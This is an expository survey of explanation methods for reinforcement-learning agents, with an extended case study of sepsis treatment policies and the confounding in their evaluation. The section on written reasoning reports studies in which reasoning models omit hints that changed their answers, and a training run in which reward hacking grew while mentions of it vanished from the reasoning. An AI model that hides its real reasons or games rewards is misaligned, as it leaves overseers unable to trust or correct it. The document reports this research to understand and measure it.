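Suppose a language model receives the grid at the edge of the ice, the agent's choice of the detour, and the two Q-values, 8.1 and 7.0. It could write that the agent took the detour because the expected return was higher. It might add that the agent had learned from earlier falls to be careful. Nothing in the inputs supports that claim, and this agent will cross the ice whenever the detour takes five steps. The language model might add it because it learned from human writing, in which people who walk round ice are usually being careful.

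Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, tested seven language models as narrators. They trained PPO agents to balance a pole on a cart and to land a simulated spacecraft. For each decision, the language model received:

- the state and the chosen action;
- a description of the task, with its goal and the effect of each action;
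- a warning about common mistakes;
- a score for each feature's influence on the decision, from integrated gradients (a method that adds up the network's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one).

The researchers compared three ways of producing the explanations. In the first, the language model reasoned step by step and wrote its explanation in one pass. In the second, it criticised and revised the explanation over four rounds, guided by scores it gave itself. In the third, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 explanations per task, written by a stronger model and checked by people.

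Human experts then scored each text from 0 to 2 on two measures. Soundness is whether the text gets the physics right and connects the action to the goal. Fidelity here means whether the text mentions the features with the highest influence scores, which is different from a surrogate's fidelity. These are the average Soundness scores for the spacecraft, over 15 states and three runs:

| Language model | One pass | Revised | Fine-tuned |
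|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Fidelity scores were nearly the same, partly because an unsound text automatically got 0 for Fidelity too. Scores were higher for the pole task, as expected with two actions and four features.

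All these language models are now old, and the best of them already got full marks, so a current model could presumably do the job without mistakes. But full marks don't guarantee that a text gives the agent's actual reasons for acting. One sample text that deserves a 2 for Soundness explains that firing the left engine reduces the tilt and helps the craft land safely, but the goal of landing safely came from the prompt. A text about landing safely would also get full marks for the landers that Juozapaitis and colleagues studied, even though shaping rewards dominated their Q-values. Soundness measures whether the action made sense, so it is closer to a test of justification. Fidelity concerns the agent only through the influence scores, and if those are misleading, a text with full marks will repeat the error.

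### Reasons found in none of the inputs

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, gave the language model that writes the explanation a rule instead of scores. They trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, put the branch that applied to the current state into plain words, and added it to the prompt. They also used agents with hand-written policies, so they knew the real reasons for every action. Few studies of explanation have had this advantage, although a decision tree can probably imitate such agents more easily than it can a deep network.

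In one task, an engineer clears rubble from a building so that a medic can reach the victims. A "Rescue" engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds some. A "Search" engineer explores every room first and walks past rubble that it can see. An expert checked GPT-4's explanations by hand, 20 for each kind of situation. These are the numbers that identified the agent's strategy correctly:

| Information about the agent's behaviour | Rescue agent, short-term goal | Search agent, ambiguous situation |
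|---|---|---|
| Branch of the tree | 20 | 18 |
| Examples of its past actions | 15 | 0 |
| None | 18 | 0 |

The bottom row shows that a narrator can be right by luck. With no information about the agent's behaviour, GPT-4 still explained the Rescue agent correctly 18 times, because that agent does what anyone would expect of a rescuer. Guessing this way fails completely for an agent that ignores visible rubble. People usually ask for an explanation when an agent does something unexpected, which is when a guess from general knowledge is most likely to be wrong.

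The branch greatly reduced the number of invented facts but did not eliminate them. In ambiguous situations, explanations based on the branch correctly named the Search agent's specific goal only 7 times out of 20. A branch contains tests, such as whether a room is unexplored, and the narrator has to infer a purpose from them. Zhang and colleagues also found that people without technical training had trouble spotting invented facts, so careful reading is a poor safeguard.

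### Language models as judges

Checking texts by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues had three language models score the spacecraft explanations by majority vote. The models matched the experts' scores for 76 per cent of texts on Soundness and 72 per cent on Fidelity. But the experts had given a 2 to 148 of the 198 texts for Soundness and 140 for Fidelity, so a judge that gave every text a 2 would have matched them 75 and 71 per cent of the time. The models did better than this comparison implies, because their agreement with the experts after correcting for chance was 0.63 for Soundness and 0.61 for Fidelity, where 1 is perfect.

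The judges were weakest at spotting unsound texts, which is where a check is most useful. They recognised about two thirds of the unsound texts and rated over 18 per cent of them fully sound. Of the 12 texts that the experts had scored 1 for Soundness, they recognised only 1. When the researchers created more unsound examples by inserting errors into correct texts, the judges caught 76 out of 95. Belouadah and colleagues describe a bias towards fluent texts that are partly correct. For example, an explanation could get full marks for a clear remark about horizontal speed even if it was vague about everything else.

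Better judges would not solve the main problem, because a judge receives only the state, the action, the influence scores and the text, and has no access to the agent. It can check whether the text agrees with the scores, but it will accept an unsupported claim about the agent's purpose if that claim is as plausible to the judge as it was to the narrator.

### Predicting what the agent would do

A more direct check is to see whether the text helps someone predict the agent's actions in altered states. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a score. A predictor sees the original situation and the decision, then predicts the decision in similar situations, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the score is

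gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A gain of 1 means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the predictor.

The agent has just walked round the ice in three steps. If the grid is altered so that the detour takes two, four, five or six steps, the agent will take the two shorter detours and cross the ice in the other two grids. A predictor who has only seen it take a detour will probably guess "detour" for all four grids and be right about two. The explanation "because ice is dangerous" leads to the same guesses, so its gain is 0. The explanation "because the detour takes fewer than five steps" leads to four correct predictions, for a gain of 1, although an expert in sound reasoning might well have preferred the first explanation.

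Explanations that seem correct can still fail the check. In the rescue task, GPT-4's explanations from the tree's branch were all correct about the Rescue agent's short-term goals. But when Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict that agent's next action from the same information, it was right only 8 times out of 20, compared with 13 times when it had no information about the agent's behaviour.

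Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. The decision tree for fertilising maize chose the expert's dose every time using different tests from the expert's, and a sentence describing that tree would have had a high gain. The check therefore needs some altered states in which rival explanations predict different actions.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train a narrator on a related principle. It sees the events leading up to a decision but not the decision itself, so it cannot simply restate the action. Other language models read its text and estimate how probable each action is, and the narrator is rewarded for sentences that make the action the agent took seem more probable. The method beat earlier ways of training narrators by 1.9 to 18.2 per cent on StarCraft battles and question-answering tasks. However, the reward covers only the decision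 being explained, so a narrator could learn to predict the agent's action from the situation and then give whatever reasons lead a reader to the same prediction.

### When the agent writes its own reasoning

When a language model is the agent, the state is the text so far and the actions are the words the model adds, including any commands to other programs. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, often by rewarding a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests. This favours written reasoning that leads to good results, but gives the model no direct incentive to mention everything that influenced its answer.

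Researchers usually test for omissions by planting an influence:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that an expert favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether its text mentions the hint.

The second step adds a known cause, much as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels. Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, and put their main result in the title of their 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A larger test followed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced the answer. These models write a long stretch of reasoning and then a separate answer for the user.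 The hint appeared in these places:

| Where the text acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore acknowledged the hint in nearly 88 per cent of cases, but the answer did so in only about a third. Someone who reads only the answer gets an explanation that usually leaves out a known cause. A reader of the reasoning still cannot tell which texts are among the 11.8 per cent that do not acknowledge the hint.

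The test has some weaknesses. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. A single switch may therefore be due to chance. The paper also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can worsen a model's answers, and when that happens, the request has changed the decision it was meant to explain. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow misleading hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores every planted hint may still omit other influences from its explanations.

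### How much a model's own explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues therefore applied their prediction check to 18 language models. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. The altered questions came from other records in the same data that differed in one or two features, so they did not describe impossible patients. Five language models predicted the answers to the altered questions.

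Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The average gain was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8 per cent) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent). In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations misled all five predictors.

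Any sensible explanation might also produce a gain, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other models. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making. However, explanations from models without that access still produced about nine tenths of the GPT-5 family's gain.

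### Why written reasoning may become less complete

The latest evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming a worse source of explanations. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied two abilities that make it less useful to a reader. The first is solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which grows as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. If a model can find an answer without written steps, the steps it does write may not be what produced the answer. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which makes a model better able to leave a reason out. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this second ability. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect measures, but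 conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Training can also remove reasons from the text while the behaviour continues. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run, the training process had access to the model's reasoning as well as its solutions. Signs of reward hacking (scoring well in ways that defeat the purpose of the task) became 26 per cent more common in the solutions, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without access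 to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Hiding the reasoning from the training process may not be enough, however, because *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that a badly specified reward can also make reasoning less revealing.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. This made the reasoning of three deliberately degraded models easier to monitor. But reasoning may let a reader predict the output and still omit what caused it, as with the narrators that Yang and colleagues trained.

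### Words compared with numbers

A sentence can express a condition ("if the detour takes fewer than five steps"), an exception or a sequence of events, which a list of scores cannot. Readers don't need to know about Q-values to understand it, and they can ask follow-up questions. If the agent is a language model, its written reasoning may also be part of how it reached its decision, which is never true of a saliency map.

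The main disadvantage of explaining an agent in words is that the explanation has no fixed relation to the agent. Anyone with the network can repeat the calculation that produces an object saliency score. A statement such as "the agent is being careful" does not come from a calculation, and someone must decide what it predicts before anyone can test it.

When a narrator turns influence scores, Q-values or a branch into text, developers can display that input beside the text so that readers can see which reasons have no counterpart in it. Written reasoning from a language model comes with no such input to check against, so researchers have to change the situation or intervene in the network's activations to find out whether a stated reason affected the decision.

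## Treatment recommendations for sepsis: what an explanation can and cannot show

Researchers have trained many agents to treat sepsis, although doctors disagree about the right treatment and nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to a different dose.

### How much fluid, how much vasopressor, and when

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, its most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low even after the patient has received fluids. *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts the hospital death rate for septic shock at over 40 per cent. In the traditional treatment it describes, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury. They give intravenous fluids until the patient stops improving, then start a vasopressor if the shock continues.

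How much fluid and vasopressor to give is still in dispute, since both can do harm. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026) reports that only about half of patients respond to fluids, and that too much fluid can hurt them. Patients on high doses of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, more often have irregular heart rhythms and poor blood supply to the limbs, though that may partly be because they are sicker. Doctors have to reconsider both doses every few hours. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of these decisions on an individual patient "largely unknowable".

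### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, turned hospital records into states, actions and rewards as follows:

1. Take the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, and divide up to 72 hours of each into four-hour steps. Each step has 48 variables, such as age, pulse and laboratory results.
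2. Sort the steps into 750 clusters with similar measurements. Each cluster is a state.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, starting with none. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 actions.
4. Give a reward of +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, with γ at 0.99.
5. Count how often each action in each state led to each next state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
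6. From these counts, calculate the action with the highest Q-value in every state.

They did this 500 times, each time with a different 80 per cent of the admissions, and used the remaining records to choose the best version.

The AI Clinician is therefore a table with 750 rows, not a deep network. Anyone can look up its advice, but the advice is harder to understand than to look up. Each row represents patients whose measurements are close to a certain average, and the table includes no explanation of why that average calls for a particular dose.

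The rows also depend partly on chance, because the clustering program starts from random positions. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the procedure, with 100 clusters, from several random starts. The resulting policies matched the first one on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. An explanation of one of these policies could be completely faithful without showing that another run would have led to a different recommended dose.

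Komorowski and colleagues tested their chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, whereas the doctors gave them 17 per cent of the time. With rewards of ±100 and so little discounting, a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8 per cent of patients would die, which is about half the 16.4 per cent who died in hospital. Yet Komorowski and colleagues also report that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed.

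Researchers have also built deep agents for the same decision. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes one that Raghu and colleagues built in 2017. It is a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimation of Q-values, and it uses the same 25 actions and a reward for survival. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) built an agent that chooses among nine actions every hour. It estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action and reports how uncertain that estimate is. Deep networks avoid the crude division into clusters, but researchers still have to judge these agents from records of what doctors did.

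### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would have done under a new policy from records of treatment under the old one. Its most common form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. The weight of a patient's record is a product over all its time steps:

w = Π π_new(a|s) / π_doctors(a|s)

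Each factor is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the doctors' policy. The value of the new policy is then the weighted average of the patients' returns.

Suppose the new policy always recommends one action in each state, and doctors choose that action half the time. The chance that a ten-step record matches the policy at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about ten of 10,000 patients match. Each of them gets a weight of 1,024, and everyone else gets 0. If eight of the ten survived, the estimated value is about 60 (ignoring discounting). If nine survived, it is about 80.

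The real figures are similar. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 did. The 25 also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 time steps compared with 13 for the whole group.

Komorowski and colleagues kept every record in the estimate by assuming that their policy takes the recommended action 99 per cent of the time and splits the remaining 1 per cent evenly among the other 24 actions. But a few records still determine most of the estimate. If doctors are equally likely to choose the recommended action or a certain alternative, choosing the alternative reduces a record's weight to about 1/2,400 of what it would have been with the recommended action.

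### Sicker patients receive more drug

A larger set of records would reduce the effect of chance but would not remove confounding, the distortion that arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. In sepsis, doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who are also more likely to die.

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 patients share the same recorded state and might receive a second vasopressor. Half have cold, mottled skin, a sign of severe illness that their doctors notice but nobody records.

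| | Second drug | No second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Normal skin | 5 of 100 died | 90 of 900 died |
| Mottled skin | 360 of 900 died | 60 of 100 died |
| All | 365 of 1,000 died | 150 of 1,000 died |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, from 10 to 5 per cent in patients with normal skin and from 60 to 40 per cent in those with mottled skin. But an agent that learns from the records has access only to the bottom row. It would estimate a Q-value of 27 for giving the drug and 70 for withholding it, so it would recommend withholding it.

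Importance sampling leads to the same mistake. It estimates that 15 per cent of patients would die if nobody received the drug, because that is the death rate among patients who did not receive it. The true figure is 35 per cent, compared with 22.5 per cent if everyone received the drug. Using ten times as many records would narrow the uncertainty around the estimate without correcting it.

In a simulator, researchers can compare such an estimate with the policy's actual performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag simulated sepsis patients and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Off-policy evaluation gave the resulting policy an optimistic score, but the policy did badly when the researchers used it to treat simulated patients.

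A simulator built from hospital records can't provide this check. In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) avoided importance sampling because so few records match. They instead tested their agent in a simulator that generates patients from the recorded transitions, and reported a recovery rate more than 3 per cent higher than the doctors'. But if the records make a helpful drug look harmful, the drug will also harm the simulated patients.

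As a simpler kind of evidence, many papers plot the death rate against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose patients received. The death rate is usually lowest where the gap is zero, as it was for the AI Clinician and for Raghu and colleagues' agent. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that never treats anyone and for one that chooses at random, and found the same U shape. For the policy that never treats, a small gap means the patient received little of the drug, and those patients were less ill to begin with. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still used a similar comparison four years later.

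### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs to anybody scored higher than the doctors for most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model. They suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation. They built their own version from the records of 5,366 patients and described a patient whose mean blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for many hours while their agent recommended no treatment.

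Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that importance sampling evaluates the no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias would have made the AI Clinician recommend no treatment most of the time, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that the example of the patient with low blood pressure came from a different model, which used hourly steps and a different selection of patients. They stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

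The objection about the single patient is fair. The defence of the evaluation is weaker, because the reply concedes that the method can favour a policy because of which patients it keeps. The AI Clinician does recommend more vasopressor, but this rules out only the simplest form of this bias. The reply also reports that simulated patients given the doctors' treatments died at the same rate as the real ones, 22.5 per cent. This shows that the model reproduces the average result of the doctors' treatments, but not that it predicts the results of different treatments.

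The two teams also disagreed about explanation. The 2018 paper called the AI Clinician's decisions "clinically interpretable". The evidence came from a second model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), which predicted from the patient's measurements whether the AI Clinician would give each drug. The measurements that most influenced the forest's predictions were medically sensible. Jeter and colleagues objected that this does not explain why a particular patient should get a particular dose, and Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the method does not work for individual patients. The forest also did not account for the size of the dose. The method gave a rough global explanation of a surrogate model, and even a perfect explanation would not have addressed confounding.

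Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who had all worked on the AI Clinician, also co-wrote *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019). The guidelines advise readers of such studies to ask whether the agent had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many records actually contributed to the evaluation, and whether the agent would behave as intended with future patients. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, because more records then match the new policy.

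### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addressed a narrower question than the AI Clinician. Its patients were already receiving norepinephrine, and the agent decided only when, if ever, to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. According to ESICM's 2025 account under the same title, the team trained the agent on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 more patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from other datasets. The study covered 232 hospitals in all.

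Lesnick summarises how the agent's advice differed from what doctors did:

| | Agent | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median start after onset of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

Patients whose treatment agreed with the agent's advice had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients).

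The researchers used SHAP to score the agent's inputs and make the policy readable. In *ABC's of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) welcome this, the external validation and the many checks with altered settings. Their main criticisms concern matters that SHAP scores would not show.

One of these is the reward, which was -20 points if the patient died and +1 point each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Without discounting, 20 dose reductions could therefore cancel out a death, and an agent might recommend vasopressin mainly because it lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. SHAP scores for the policy would be the same whether the agent was collecting these small rewards or saving lives. Reward decomposition could distinguish the two by showing the expected points from dose reductions and survival separately.

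Another criticism is that the state's 14 variables did not include whether the patient had received the right antibiotics or whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control. Murray and colleagues cite an E-value of 1.46, which measures how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the result. An unrecorded factor with an association of at least 46 per cent with both the treatment and death could account for the whole apparent benefit. That is a much weaker influence than the one in the invented example, where patients with mottled skin were nine times as likely to receive the drug.

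In randomised trials, the comparison does not depend on which patients doctors chose to treat. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate in which vasopressin and similar drugs lowered the risk of death by 5 per cent, with a margin of error from a 13 per cent reduction to a 4 per cent increase. These trials didn't test the agent's timing, so they do not refute OVISS, but they make a large benefit less likely. Hiroto and colleagues consider earlier vasopressin promising but still investigational. They report that current guidelines suggest adding it at norepinephrine doses of about 0.25 to 0.50. Lesnick calls the study "not practice-changing". Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians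 do.

### A policy that doctors could inspect

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, designed a policy small enough for doctors to check in full. They used 15,653 intensive care stays in which patients had low blood pressure, and reduced the treatment options to four: nothing, fluids, vasopressors or both. The method works like this:

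1. Learn a measure of how similar two patients' conditions are, and adjust it with doctors' feedback.
2. Among moments when the mean pressure was below 65, find groups of similar patients who received different treatments. These are the decision regions.
3. Let the agent choose a treatment only in those regions, and follow usual practice everywhere else.

This reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 decision regions. A single chart can show the policy, the average measurements in each region, and what tended to follow each treatment. Because the agent usually does what doctors do, far more records match its policy. The effective number of patients in the evaluation was between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

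Much of what the inspection found made medical sense. For example, the agent treated less in regions with higher blood pressure. In region 2, where blood pressure was slightly low but the other measurements were not alarming, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment, while doctors tended to give vasopressors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have been reacting to blood pressure alone.

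Other recommendations looked doubtful. Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen, so doctors may have avoided giving more for fear of fluid in the lungs, but the agent recommended both more fluid and vasopressors. In regions 17 and 18, where blood pressure was lowest, two versions of the policy recommended doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues think the agent may have learned that treatment makes little difference in such severe cases, and say this needs more discussion.

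Confounding could produce the same recommendation. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment more highly. A chart helps doctors notice the recommendation, but it can't show which explanation is correct.

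Nanayakkara and colleagues' deep agent made the opposite recommendation, consistently advising vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors gave them only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The researchers tried other algorithms and got similar results. They attribute the gap to decisions by families and doctors to stop life-prolonging treatment, which the data did not contain. Yet the agent's value estimates looked sensible, since it linked low blood pressure and failing organs to a higher risk of death.

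### One recommendation and several explanations

Consider one of the 2,000 invented patients. She is receiving norepinephrine at 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is within the range where guidelines suggest adding a second drug but leave the timing to the doctor. A deep agent trained on the records in the table advises against adding it. The main methods of explanation might report the following:

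| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | Her norepinephrine dose and blood pressure contributed most to the advice |
| Probe and intervention | The network represents how well her kidneys work, and changing this does not alter the advice |
| Surrogate tree | No second drug while norepinephrine is below 0.40 and lactate is below 4 |
| Expected consequences | 15% risk of death without the drug, 36.5% with it |
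| Decisive moments | A gap of 43 between the Q-values, so this is an important decision |
| Words | Patients in her condition survived more often without the drug |

All of these explanations could be faithful, and the sentence in the last row is true of the records. The advice is still wrong, because the drug lowers the risk of death whether or not her skin is mottled. A doctor who doubted the advice might even be persuaded by the fourth row, because it gives a precise and medically relevant reason.

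The same methods can expose other errors. If Shapley values attributed most of a recommendation to the patient's bed number, a doctor would know that something had gone wrong. Even a high score for a sensible feature, such as a laboratory result, can reveal a possible problem. The AI Clinician's data recorded some of these results at the time staff took the blood sample, before doctors could have received them. A high score for one of them would be a reason to ask whether it would arrive in time for the treatment decision.

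A surrogate tree could reveal an unsafe dose. Jeter and colleagues describe how one might arise in an agent with four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure collapses, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure recovers, all within one step. The record may then show a vasopressor given at normal pressure, and an agent could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. The tree would have a branch that recommends a vasopressor at normal pressure, which a doctor would recognise as dangerous.

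Comparing an agent with doctors can also reveal a badly designed set of actions. When Gottesman and colleagues let an agent decide only whether to put patients on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but the tube was the only treatment it could choose. The problem disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

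People can recognise all these errors because they already know that bed numbers are irrelevant, or that a vasopressor is dangerous at normal blood pressure. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the second drug. An agent's advice would be most valuable where doctors disagree, but in those cases they also have the least knowledge to check its explanation against.

An explanation can still lead a doctor to suspect confounding. If she reads the list of features the agent uses, she may notice that it leaves out mottled skin, much as Murray and colleagues noticed the missing antibiotics in OVISS. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking expert clinicians whether important information is missing from the state. But this works only for influences somebody thinks of, and it doesn't show how much an omission changes the advice. To find out whether the drug helps, researchers have to give it to some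 patients and not to others for reasons unrelated to how ill they are.

### Tests in patients

None of the studies above used an agent's advice to treat a patient. Murray and colleagues say that most AI tools in critical care have not been tested this way either. The same is true of the newest agents. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) evaluates its policy on past records because its researchers do not test on live patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses patient cases to study how critical care doctors respond to AI advice. The OVISS team, however, plans to use its model in real clinical settings and later expand it nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

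*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial that tests a question close to the one in OVISS, but without an agent. The trial compares two rules for starting vasopressin, at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute (with other vasopressors converted to the equivalent dose). Each hospital follows one rule for a period and then switches to the other, although doctors may depart from it when a patient's condition requires this.

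The rule depends on the hospital and the period, not on how ill a patient is, so a difference in deaths between the two rules would be much better evidence about early vasopressin than an association in old records. But it would not show whether the OVISS agent is right about which patients should get the drug and when. Testing that would take a trial in which doctors receive the agent's advice for some patients and follow a simple threshold for the others.

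## Whether explanations help people judge an agent's decisions

Even a faithful explanation is no use if the person reading it can't do anything better as a result. Researchers have therefore tested explanations on people, from students watching video games to doctors prescribing for simulated patients. The results depend heavily on which of four things the researchers measured:

- preference, meaning which explanation people like best or find clearest;
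- self-reported trust in the agent;
- prediction, meaning whether people can tell what the agent will do;
- the quality of people's own decisions when they have the agent's advice.

Preference and trust can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose an agent's advice is right for 70 patients in 100, and a doctor working alone is right for 75. If a persuasive explanation leads her to follow the advice every time, she will trust the agent more but be right for only 70 patients. To do better than 75, she has to follow the advice mostly when it is right, and a questionnaire about trust does not measure whether she does.

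*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) comes closer to measuring this. It asked people how much they trusted an agent, but also let them choose the states in which they would take control from it, and checked whether they chose the right ones.

Correct predictions are better evidence than ratings, but they have limits. Someone might correctly predict that the agent with the mistyped penalty will cross the ice, without realising that it shouldn't. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) add in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that the next action may be easy to guess and reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. They suggest other tests with a right answer, such as picking the agent's goal from a list or finding the change to a situation that would make the agent act differently. When people work alongside an agent,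 researchers can measure the team's score. No test suits every explanation. For example, a counterfactual question is a poor test of a counterfactual explanation, because the explanation already contains the answer.

Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since people may do just as well without one. They would keep the questionnaires, because comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether an explanation has made people confidently wrong.

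### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple war game where it had to attack one of four quarters of the map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars that split each Q-value by kind of reward, and a fourth saw the game with both. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and any explanation. At the end they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of correct points.

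The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Across all four groups, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was weaker and may be due to chance (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also helped eight participants find a fault in the agent. It expected large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned this during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. No one without reward bars noticed the fault.

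Some of the improvement may be due to wording. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 saw reward bars, which the researchers had introduced as the AI's prediction of its future score.

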